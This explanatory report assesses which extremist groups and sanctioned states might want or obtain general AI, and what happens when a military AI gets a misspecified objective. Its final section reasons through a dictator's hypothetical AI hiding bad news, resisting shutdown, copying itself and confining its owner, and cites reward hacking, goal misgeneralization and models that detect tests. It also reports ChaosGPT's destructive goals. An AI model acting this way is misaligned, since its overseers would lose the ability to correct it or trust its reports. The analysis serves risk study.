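A few groups have ambitions well beyond a single homeland. One of al-Qaeda's ultimate goals, according to *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), is to impose Islamic law on the whole world. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) adds would-be dictators outside government, such as the leader of an extremist group or "an erratic tech billionaire". A decisive weapon would be useful to people like these, but only if it obeyed them.

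### Who would want to destroy humanity?

In *Agential Risks*, Torres argues that anyone who deliberately tried to cause human extinction would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", or wanting everyone else to die too. Torres knew of no notable group that was both. In 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves because they expected to board a spacecraft following a comet, but they attacked nobody else. Apocalyptic groups that hope for mass slaughter usually expect some of their own members to survive it.

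Torres sorts the agents who might destroy the world into five types. Three are religious terrorists, violent environmentalists and "idiosyncratic" people with private grudges, such as school shooters. The other two are superintelligence, which could be dangerous even if nobody wanted it to be, and "rogue states", which Torres thinks are more likely to impose a lasting tyranny than to cause extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) instead classifies agents by their goals: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war or causing extinction. Goals are the better guide to who would want general AI, because an uncontrollable machine would serve some goals much better than others.

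Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential terrorism" to mean violence by non-state actors that might end humanity or cause civilisation to collapse. They describe three ideologies that could lead a group to attempt it, and an uncontrollable AI would suit none of them well. People who believe that a catastrophe will purify the world, for example, often expect to live in the better world that follows, so they would need an AI that killed only the people they wanted dead and then stopped.

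Extreme environmentalists want to save the rest of nature from human beings. In 1972 two students in Chicago founded a group called RISE, which planned to kill off humanity with diseases and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors. A superintelligence that took the planet's resources for its own purposes could also wipe out the species such a group wanted to protect. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with home-made bombs, wanted to bring down industrial civilisation. Someone with his views would be much more likely to attack a data centre than to try to develop general AI.

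The third ideology is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering. No one could suffer if all life ended, so a believer might conclude that ending it would be kind. Torres expects such a person to prefer a weapon that would either kill everybody or do nothing, because a catastrophe with survivors would add to the suffering. A superintelligence might kill everybody, but it might also keep people alive in misery or create new minds that suffer.

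Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt this ideology. But in May 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old who thought it wrong to bring people into the world without their consent, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. They take some comfort from how hard it would be to do alone. A plotter who needs help must find others with the same rare wish, and any of them may talk. RISE collapsed after two recruits went to the authorities. If 20 people know about a plot and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the plot has only about a one in eight chance of staying secret (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). General AI could remove much of this protection by doing the accomplices' work.

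Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the chance of terrorists ending humanity "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. Their examples support the view that few groups have this motive. They name only five with such beliefs, and of those, one killed only its own members and another is known mainly for a manifesto. But they published in August 2023, and they based much of their confidence on how difficult such an attack would be, which AI could change.

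Terrorists might not need a superintelligence of their own. A sympathiser inside an AI company could remove the safeguards from the company's system, which would take far less skill than building one. Or a government might hastily remove the safeguards from its own system to hunt down a group that had attacked it. In that case, the terrorists could contribute to a disaster without having any interest in AI.

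### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other modern group to combining a wish for apocalypse with the means to attempt it. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partly blind yoga teacher who opened a school in Tokyo in 1984 and claimed that he could levitate. His teaching mixed Buddhism and Hinduism with the Christian idea of Armageddon, which he expected to be a third world war. He taught that only people with great spiritual merit or Aum's protection would survive.

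At first Asahara said Aum could prevent the war or reduce the number of deaths. Later he believed that Aum had to start it, and that he would emerge as a new Christ. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* says Aum hoped to set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Asahara spoke more of an American attack on Japan.

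By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed tens of thousands more in Russia. More than a thousand lived in its communes, where they cut themselves off from their families and handed over everything they owned. Aum also ran a profitable chain of computer shops, staffed largely by followers who worked for almost nothing. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to more than a billion.

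Aum attracted able people, including a chemist and a biologist with postgraduate training who worked on its weapons programmes, and an astrophysicist who ran its science department. Many of these recruits had been dissatisfied with conventional careers and wanted a purpose and a community, much as Abrahms would expect. Their leader's aims were apocalyptic, and most ordinary members knew nothing about the weapons.

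Aum's members committed murder before the cult failed to win seats in parliament, which is when Kallenborn and Ackerman say it turned to violence. In November 1989 they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping families sue the cult, along with his wife and baby son. All 25 of Aum's candidates lost badly in the election of February 1990. The defeat seems to have convinced Asahara that he could not save the Japanese by persuasion, and the cult began trying to make weapons that could kill on a huge scale.

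Aum's biological weapons failed. Between 1990 and 1993 members released what they believed to be deadly germs or toxins several times in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. Hardly anyone noticed, apart from neighbours who complained about a bad smell. Aum also bought a sheep station in Australia, where it looked for uranium, and tried to obtain a machine for causing earthquakes.

The chemical programme did better. In June 1994 Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. Seven people died, and an eighth died years later. The police suspected a local man whose wife had been poisoned. The cult was also building a factory near Mount Fuji to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly.

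On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's buildings, and the cult hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. In March its leaders learned that the police were planning a raid. They decided to disrupt the raid by attacking the Tokyo subway, and their chemists quickly made a small, impure batch of sarin. On the morning of 20 March, five members released it on trains that passed near the government district. One of the five was a heart surgeon and three had studied physics. Torres counts 12 deaths, and Kallenborn and Ackerman count 13. The usual figure is now 14, because a woman severely disabled by the attack died in 2020. Thousands of others needed treatment, most for mild symptoms.

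The police raided the cult two days later. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

### Why Aum failed, and how AI might differ

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted a world war, but his largest attack killed 14 people, partly because the group lacked technical experience. Making a weapon in large amounts and spreading it effectively requires very different skills from making it in a laboratory, and people learn those skills mainly through practice. Aum could not hire experienced outsiders without revealing its plans. Its own scientists were clever, but many were young and doing work that was new to them.

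The cult's organisation made this worse. Asahara promoted people for their devotion and moved from one fantastic project to the next. Members who tried to leave risked imprisonment or death, so few would have dared to tell him that a favourite weapon did not work. There was also no good reason to think that killing commuters would make the United States attack Japan. His followers carried out many of his orders competently, but nobody could make him think clearly about whether those orders would achieve his goal.

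Luck also saved many lives. A purer batch could have killed far more people, and Aum might have had time to make one if the police had not been closing in. The low death toll is therefore a poor measure of what such a group could do. Aum had at least five years to experiment, partly because the Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion.

Some of Aum's difficulties would be smaller in an AI project. Programmers don't risk poisoning themselves, and they can test much of their software in private. In 2000 the Japanese police discovered that companies linked to the cult had written software for dozens of businesses and government bodies, including the Defence Agency. A cult with enough good programmers might therefore find AI easier to work with than germs. A capable AI could also provide the expertise that Aum could not recruit.

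Money would be a greater obstacle now, since even a billion dollars is a small fraction of what a leading AI company spends in a year. The more serious danger is that a cult would overcome its technical problems but keep its bad habits. Aum's weapons usually had no effect when they failed, whereas a malfunctioning powerful AI could take actions its makers had not intended. A follower who noticed the problem might be as afraid to report it as an official in a dictatorship would be. Asahara also wanted a catastrophe that spared the faithful and made him their saviour, which would be a difficult goal to specify for an AI.

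### ChaosGPT

Building a nerve agent factory takes years of commitment, but giving a harmful goal to an existing AI can take a few minutes. At the end of March 2023, a programmer released Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's language models pursue a goal on their own by breaking it into steps and searching the web. Within about a week, an anonymous user had used it to create ChaosGPT. The user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, manipulate people and attain immortality, and set it to run without asking permission for each step.

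ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found articles about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It tried to get a second AI agent to help with the research, but that agent refused because its instructions were to be peaceful. ChaosGPT then posted threats on Twitter and gained thousands of followers before Twitter suspended its account. It never acquired a weapon, money or access to anything dangerous, and had no workable plan for getting them.

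ChaosGPT's creator was probably joking or looking for attention, and posted videos of the results. The project is therefore good evidence that someone will give an AI a destructive goal once doing so is free and easy, but poor evidence that anyone wants humanity to die. Someone may press a "doomsday button" for fun because they think it does nothing, a possibility Torres overlooks by assuming that whoever presses it must want the outcome.

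Many people would stop joking if they thought the machine might succeed, but they would have to recognize when it could, and AI agents have improved greatly since 2023. ChaosGPT failed because its model wasn't capable enough, so we can't infer from its failure what would happen if someone tried again with a much better one. Companies can train their models to refuse such instructions, but anyone who can modify an open-weight model (one that people can download and run themselves) can try to remove that training.

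### People who would welcome a successor

A few people want AI to take humanity's place because they think it would be better than us. In *The Artilect War* (2005), AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a conflict between people who wanted to build godlike machines, even at the risk of human extinction, and people who wanted to stop them. He mostly sided with the builders, though with misgivings. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. Elon Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans before machines.

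Grouping these men with Asahara would be unfair. People who welcome an AI successor mostly imagine a gradual handover, perhaps over generations, and may think of the machines as humanity's children. Someone can believe that AI will or should replace people one day without wanting to kill anyone now. They could also work hard on safety, hoping to produce a successor worth having.

But unlike nearly all terrorists, these people want general AI itself, and some have spent their careers building it. They could do harm without plotting to, because a developer who thought human extinction acceptable if the machines flourished might take less care to keep them under control. Nobody has a reliable count of the developers who think this way. Most of those who discuss the matter in public say they want people to remain in charge, and a developer who disagreed would still have to work with colleagues,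 investors and regulators who want humanity to survive.

### Wanting help and wanting the machine

An attacker can want help from AI without wanting general AI. According to court documents, Bartkus asked an AI chat program about explosives before he bombed the clinic. He needed answers to a few questions, and a system able to run a war would have been no more useful to him. Aum's chemists and biologists would probably also have wanted help with specific tasks, as do the armed groups that already use AI for propaganda and planning.

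Torres treats less capable AI as a tool and a superintelligence as an agent that makes its own decisions. Most attackers want a tool, because they have already chosen a target and want to decide for themselves when to stop. Abrahms (2015) reports in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* that fighters who are further from their leaders have more freedom and are more inclined to attack civilians. This suggests that leaders who already struggle to restrain distant fighters have another good reason to worry about a machine that acts without orders.

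General AI would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to rule, to replace humanity, or to run a long campaign without accomplices. Far more people want help with an attack. But this difference matters less as AI improves. If the best helper available is a general AI, an attacker who wants advice on a single bombing will use it, and will then have a far more powerful machine than the attack required.

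## Could sanctioned states and armed groups obtain general AI?

Anyone with a rack of good servers can now run an AI model about as capable as the best one on sale three months ago. North Korea and the richest armed groups could therefore have general AI today by its looser definitions, though nobody has it yet by the stricter ones. Hardly any sanctioned states or armed groups could build a leading model from scratch, but they might download, steal, copy or rent one that someone else has built.

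### The cost of building

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

North Korea's economy produces roughly $30 billion a year, by South Korean estimates. Its power stations generate about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, more than a third of that. Iran's economy is roughly ten times as large, but in 2025 power shortages repeatedly closed its offices and schools. Russia has enough power and could probably find the money, though it is also paying for the war in Ukraine. But American sanctions forbid anyone to sell it advanced chips. Islamic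 State took in between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2014, when it taxed millions of people and sold oil from the land it held in Iraq and Syria, but even the higher figure would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's spending at its current rate.

However, a good model costs much less than these figures suggest, because the leaders also serve millions of customers and pay for many failed experiments. A chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of the models it released. A follower who can see which ideas worked should be able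 to skip many experiments.

Two Chinese companies spent far less. MiniMax paid $141 million for research computing in a year, and Z.ai paid $216 million. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, said was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The $216 million covers the year to mid-2025 and leaves out equipment that Z.ai owned, so it probably understates what GLM-5.2 cost. Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to show that followers save on experiments. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

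Even so, North Korea could afford a budget like Z.ai's. Its hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. That total is more than nine times what Z.ai paid for a year of research computing, although some of the money is lost in laundering and the rest has to help pay for missiles and much else. North Korea has more trouble getting things that stolen money cannot easily buy, especially chips, steady power and experienced people.

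An older Epoch AI study found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a leading model, and energy only 2–6%. North Korean students have won medals in international programming contests, but probably few, if any, have trained a very large model. Russia has many able mathematicians and programmers, but about 100,000 computer specialists left the country in 2022, according to its digital minister.

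### What the three states are doing

There is no public sign that North Korea, Iran or Russia is building general AI as a weapon. Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, the main Russian search company, offer chatbots, and in November 2025 Sberbank released the weights of a model with about 700 billion parameters. Russia still relies on China, and at the start of 2025 President Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. The Russian army is interested in more immediate uses of AI. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, used AI to find targets by itself and carried a small commercial Nvidia computer.

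In March 2025, Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed by Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Officials said it would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. They seem to care more about independence from foreign suppliers than about competing with the leading AI developers. Iran has since fought Israel and the United States, which must have left little money or electricity for large data centres.

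North Korea is the hardest to judge. In February 2025 its state media showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University studying ChatGPT. That September Kim Jong Un watched a test of attack drones and called developing AI for them a top priority. Daily NK, a news site in Seoul that relies on anonymous sources inside the country, has reported that North Korean military intelligence set up a centre for hacking with AI. All of this concerns drones and hacking, where even mediocre AI is immediately useful. A secret programme to build general AI is possible, but a data centre that used a third of the country's electricity would be very hard to hide from satellites.

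### Free downloads

Open-weight models remove most of the cost of training. Yandex, for example, built the larger version of its 2025 model from Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba gives away. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American research institute CSIS, counted 368,944 text-generating models on the website Hugging Face in May 2026, though most are variations on a much smaller number of originals.

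The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best commercial models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a commercial model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Other tests give longer gaps. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Raschka's figures also exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the full gap is larger.

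For anyone who wants a weapon, hacking skill matters more than the overall score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading model for 11 steps and then stalled, even though nobody was defending the network. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

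Once a model's weights are public, its makers cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or ban users. Training it to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, since refusals barely hindered UK AISI's testers.

The main obstacle left is hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1.1 terabytes of memory, so it needs two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The pair costs somewhat over half a million dollars. A government or a rich armed group could easily afford that, and so could quite a few individuals.

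This route could narrow if companies stop giving their models away. Chinese developers might keep their best models to themselves, by choice or on government orders, and they may also fall behind. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared, but by late November Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. North Korea and Iran have no influence over any of this. They can keep the models they have already downloaded, but whether they get better ones depends largely on the Chinese government and a few Chinese companies.

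### Stealing a model

Stealing a company's newest model would avoid the wait of several months. Nobody has publicly reported such a theft from a leading company. The nearest case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online about a week after Meta shared it with approved researchers in February 2023. Hundreds of people already had access, so LLaMA was much easier to leak than a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

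The companies' defences are not strong enough to rule out theft. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report that assessors placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five security levels defined by RAND. That may be enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not a highly capable state. Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive material. Both measures would slow the companies' work, so a company that fears losing the race has a reason to delay them.

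Weaker attackers can sometimes break in too. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from a small security firm in India had broken into OpenAI. To steal a model, an attacker would still have to find the weights and copy an enormous file without anyone noticing. But the case suggests that AI can make up for a team's small size, and that a group could use one company's model to steal from another.

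North Korea is a much more likely thief than any armed group. Its hackers robbed the exchange Bybit by compromising a company whose software Bybit relied on. It also has thousands of workers abroad who take remote jobs with Western technology companies under false names, and any of them hired by an AI company would have inside access. Insiders are a danger in this industry. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China.

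### Copying a model from its answers

A developer can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is not inherently wrong. Google uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models, and academics use it in research. A company that sells access to its model therefore has to tell would-be copiers apart from customers who ask a lot of questions.

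The documented cases involve Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models in this way since at least late 2024. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged that three of the six used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also argued that the copies were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

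Distillation would help a sanctioned state less than it has helped these companies, which already had capable models, skilled staff and many chips. A developer without those would have little to improve. The copy also tends to lag behind the original, and the copier has to start again whenever a better model appears. Copying will probably get harder as American companies learn to recognise it. But North Korea or Iran can let Chinese companies do the copying and download the results, as long as those companies keep publishing them.

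### Smuggled chips and rented machines

Smugglers have already supplied advanced chips to Russia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers built for AI to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 9,000 chips. China has also received smuggled chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had uncovered a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

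The Russian shipment was large for a smuggler but small for an AI company. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, all 1,111 servers would draw about 11 megawatts, around 1% of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. That is enough to run hundreds of copies of an open-weight model or train a modest one, but not to keep up with the leading AI companies. Smuggled servers also come without the manufacturer's repairs and support. It is unclear whether chips are becoming easier to obtain, because American prosecutors are pursuing smugglers while the government lets more chips into China. More chips in China will give North Korea more opportunities to buy some there.

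A state or armed group that rents a model does not need to own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in North Korea, Iran or Russia, but the 24,000 accounts show that large numbers of customers can disguise themselves, at least for a while. A rented model is well suited to crime but would make a poor decisive weapon, because the supplier can watch how customers use it and cut them off when they most need it.

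Suppliers have less control over customers who rent only the chips and run an open-weight model on them. Chinese companies have reportedly used Nvidia chips this way in data centres in South-East Asia. A North Korean front company might do the same on a small scale, but a new customer who wanted thousands of chips for months would probably attract questions.

### What they use AI for now

So far sanctioned states have used AI mostly to do familiar things faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get remote jobs at large American companies and do the work, earning money for their government. Many seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among government-backed hackers, for tasks such as studying targets and writing deceptive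 emails. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that queried an open-weight Chinese model and ran the commands it returned. The team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence.

China, which has far more resources, has gone further. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported did not work. Open-weight models have since overtaken the 2025 versions of Claude, so sanctioned states may now be able to carry out similar attacks.

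Armed groups have used AI mainly for propaganda. CSIS reports that the Afghan branch of Islamic State has run AI training courses for its propagandists since 2023 and made fake news bulletins with artificial presenters. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered workshops on AI images and a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots. Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of technology, note that analysts have warned of such misuse since at least 2018.

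A few attackers have also asked AI for technical help. According to CSIS, Indian investigators say the main suspect in the November 2025 Delhi bombing used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive rocket. The bomb that went off was in a car, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

By the autumn of 2026, no major terrorist attack had depended on AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, in which AI would aid the attackers rather than be the weapon itself. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports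 that analysts think the jihadi movement is now too fractured to organise an attack as sophisticated as those of 11 September 2001, but that new technology creates dangers just as great.

### Cheap tools by choice?

CSIS expects armed groups to keep choosing cheap, proven tools. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that tries something new risks wasting money and exposing its members. But these groups could not have obtained general AI even if they had wanted it, so their record is as consistent with a lack of means as with a lack of interest.

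North Korea built nuclear weapons, so it does not always prefer cheap tools. Its modest use of AI more likely reflects a shortage of chips, or a belief that its nuclear weapons already protect it. Islamic State is better evidence of a real preference for cheap tools. Even at its richest, it relied on ordinary social media and fitted small shop-bought drones to drop grenades. It developed some weapons, but mostly simple ones that it could make in large numbers.

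The record is also biased, because AI companies can report only the misuse they catch on their own services. A competent group running an open-weight model on its own servers would not appear in those reports, so the reports probably understate how skilled hostile users are.

Islamic State's drones also suggest that which of the two explanations is right may not matter for long. The group did not invent small drones or pay to develop them, but it adopted them quickly once anyone could buy one. If general AI becomes cheap and reliable, the preference for cheap, proven tools that now keeps armed groups away from it will give them a reason to use it.

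### Falling costs and the leader's head start

The price of a given AI ability is falling quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. Suppose a new ability costs $1 billion to obtain and the price falls tenfold each year. Iran might be able to afford it immediately, and a rich armed group might after a year, when it would cost $100 million. After four years it would cost $100,000, which one person with savings could afford.

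Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but they thought this might only reflect the state of the technology at the time. They also thought it was impossible, for the moment, to keep people from getting help from AI.

States and groups that obtain general AI late will still face rivals with better systems, and the gap could grow. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and AI then doubles its speed of research, while a follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the follower will need 15 months to reach the leader's position instead of three. This scenario has some support, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But there is no clear sign yet that open-weight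 models are falling further behind, perhaps because followers use AI in their research too.

The leader would also run far more copies of its AI. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million leading AI agents at once. Russia's 1,111 servers could hold about 550 copies of a model the size of Ergo. Even if each copy did the work of 100 agents, they would equal only 55,000 agents, about 1/600 of Epoch's lowest estimate for the world. A sanctioned state that obtained general AI six months late, with a few thousand smuggled chips, would therefore have little chance of dominating anyone.

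But an attacker who wants only to do damage needs to be ahead of the victim's defences, not ahead of the leader. UK AISI thinks the gap gives defenders a short time to prepare, since they can use the best commercial models before attackers get similar ones free. This helps only if they act in that time. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

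## What happens if a military AI is given a badly specified objective?

A sanctioned state or armed group that obtains general AI still has to tell it what to do. The AI's objective is misspecified if its goal or reward differs from what the people who set it want. This is usually a nuisance in weak software, but a system with a misspecified objective that can plan, write code and direct weapons could start a war, and its makers might be unable to stop it.

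### How an objective goes wrong

People can rarely measure exactly what they want. American commanders in Vietnam wanted to wear down the enemy's ability to fight, but they had no good measure of that, so they counted enemy dead. Officers' careers came to depend on the count. Some units inflated their figures, and some counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers.

An AI can go wrong in much the same way. Its makers choose a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want. The system then finds a way to raise the proxy without producing what they wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points rather than for finishing the race. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

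A more capable system is more likely to find such a flaw. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets the highest score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. A system that considers 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding one, while a system that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it because it scores best. An objective that worked well for years with a weak system can therefore fail when a more capable system replaces it.

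Rendall and colleagues distinguish this from a second fault, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this second fault in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a system on a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right end.

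If a military AI is trained to obey its commander in exercises where every order arrives over one radio channel, it could instead learn to obey whoever uses that channel. Nobody would notice until an enemy captured the transmitter. More varied exercises might prevent this, but rewriting the objective would not, because the objective was correct.

### A regime that asks for survival

Suppose a dictator orders a general AI to minimise the chance that the country's leaders are removed from power in the next ten years, and gives it control of the armed forces and the security police. Such an order would be natural for a ruler who cares mainly about survival, as Kim Jong Un probably does.

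The system estimates a 30% chance that a hostile neighbour will attack, and a 60% chance that the attack would bring the leaders down. Waiting therefore carries an 18% risk that the leaders fall. The system estimates that risk at 15% if it launches a surprise attack on the neighbour, so attacking scores better. A million deaths would not change the score, because the order mentioned only the leaders. If the order had treated those deaths as equal to even four percentage points of risk, attacking would have scored 19, which is worse than the 18 for waiting.

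The system could also score well by hiding bad news. Nobody can observe the true chance of a coup, so the makers would probably score the system on an estimate built from police reports and intercepted calls. Deleting a report of a disloyal general lowers that estimate as much as winning the general over, and is much easier. Even with a perfect measure, the system would have reason to hide bad news, because news of unrest can encourage plotters, and a ruler who hears that the system is doing badly may replace it with something worse at preventing coups.

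The same arithmetic favours resisting shutdown, even if nobody has programmed in an instinct for survival. If the estimated risk is 10% with the system running and 25% without it, switching it off adds 15 percentage points. Any method of preventing shutdown will improve the score if it adds less risk than that. Bengio makes the general argument in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that an autonomous system pursuing almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist.

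Rendall and colleagues describe how a superintelligence might do this by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running. They also quote Lukas Gloor, an AI risk researcher, who suggests it could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Sanctioned states would be obvious recipients.

The dictator in the example might not be safe from the machine, even though its purpose is to protect the leaders. The order covers their position, but not their freedom or their authority over the system. The machine could therefore lock the dictator in a bunker with no access to the off switch, because a ruler held that way is very hard to overthrow.

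This reasoning identifies actions that would score well, but a real system might not find them or carry them out, and a system with little power could do neither. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power for misaligned goals posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

### Why more rules don't fully solve it

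The dictator's engineers could forbid each of these actions, but each rule would leave gaps. If they forbid striking first, the system could provoke the neighbour into firing the first shot. If they require it to report all bad news, it could bury the important report in ten thousand pages. If they require it to accept shutdown, it could arrange promotions so that nobody with the authority to shut it down would want to.

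At a London conference in 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a story about an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In the story, the drone's operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. DefenseScoop reported on the uproar that followed and the miscommunication behind it. Hamilton later said that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, so the story clearly illustrates the problem but is not evidence that it has happened.

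Rules still help, especially broad ones. A requirement to get permission before doing anything irreversible blocks more bad plans than a ban on one kind of attack, including many that nobody has thought of. A weak system may never find the remaining gaps in the rules.

Some researchers would rather leave the system unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this idea. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out is worth 8 − 4, or 4, on average. If the system first gives the owner a chance to stop it, and the owner always judges correctly, the owner prevents the loss and the average rises to 8, so the system does better by deferring.

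That advantage depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides no better than a coin toss, half the good plans and half the bad ones go ahead, and deferring is worth only 2. The system would then do better to ignore the owner. A well-informed machine would have reason to distrust the judgement of a dictator whose officials conceal bad news. At best, the method produces a machine that serves its owner's wishes, so it would not protect neighbouring countries from an owner who wanted to attack them.

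### Why military use makes it worse

Secrecy keeps out people who might notice a mistake. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A secret weapons programme would be very unlikely to do the same. Democracies have a milder version of the problem. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* describes contracts under which AI companies were to help the Pentagon forecast the dangers of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that the companies have the forecasting expertise that the contracts attribute to them.

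Armies also have few realistic tests. If a system behaves well in 300 simulated crises, engineers can be only about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and only if the simulations resemble a real war. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

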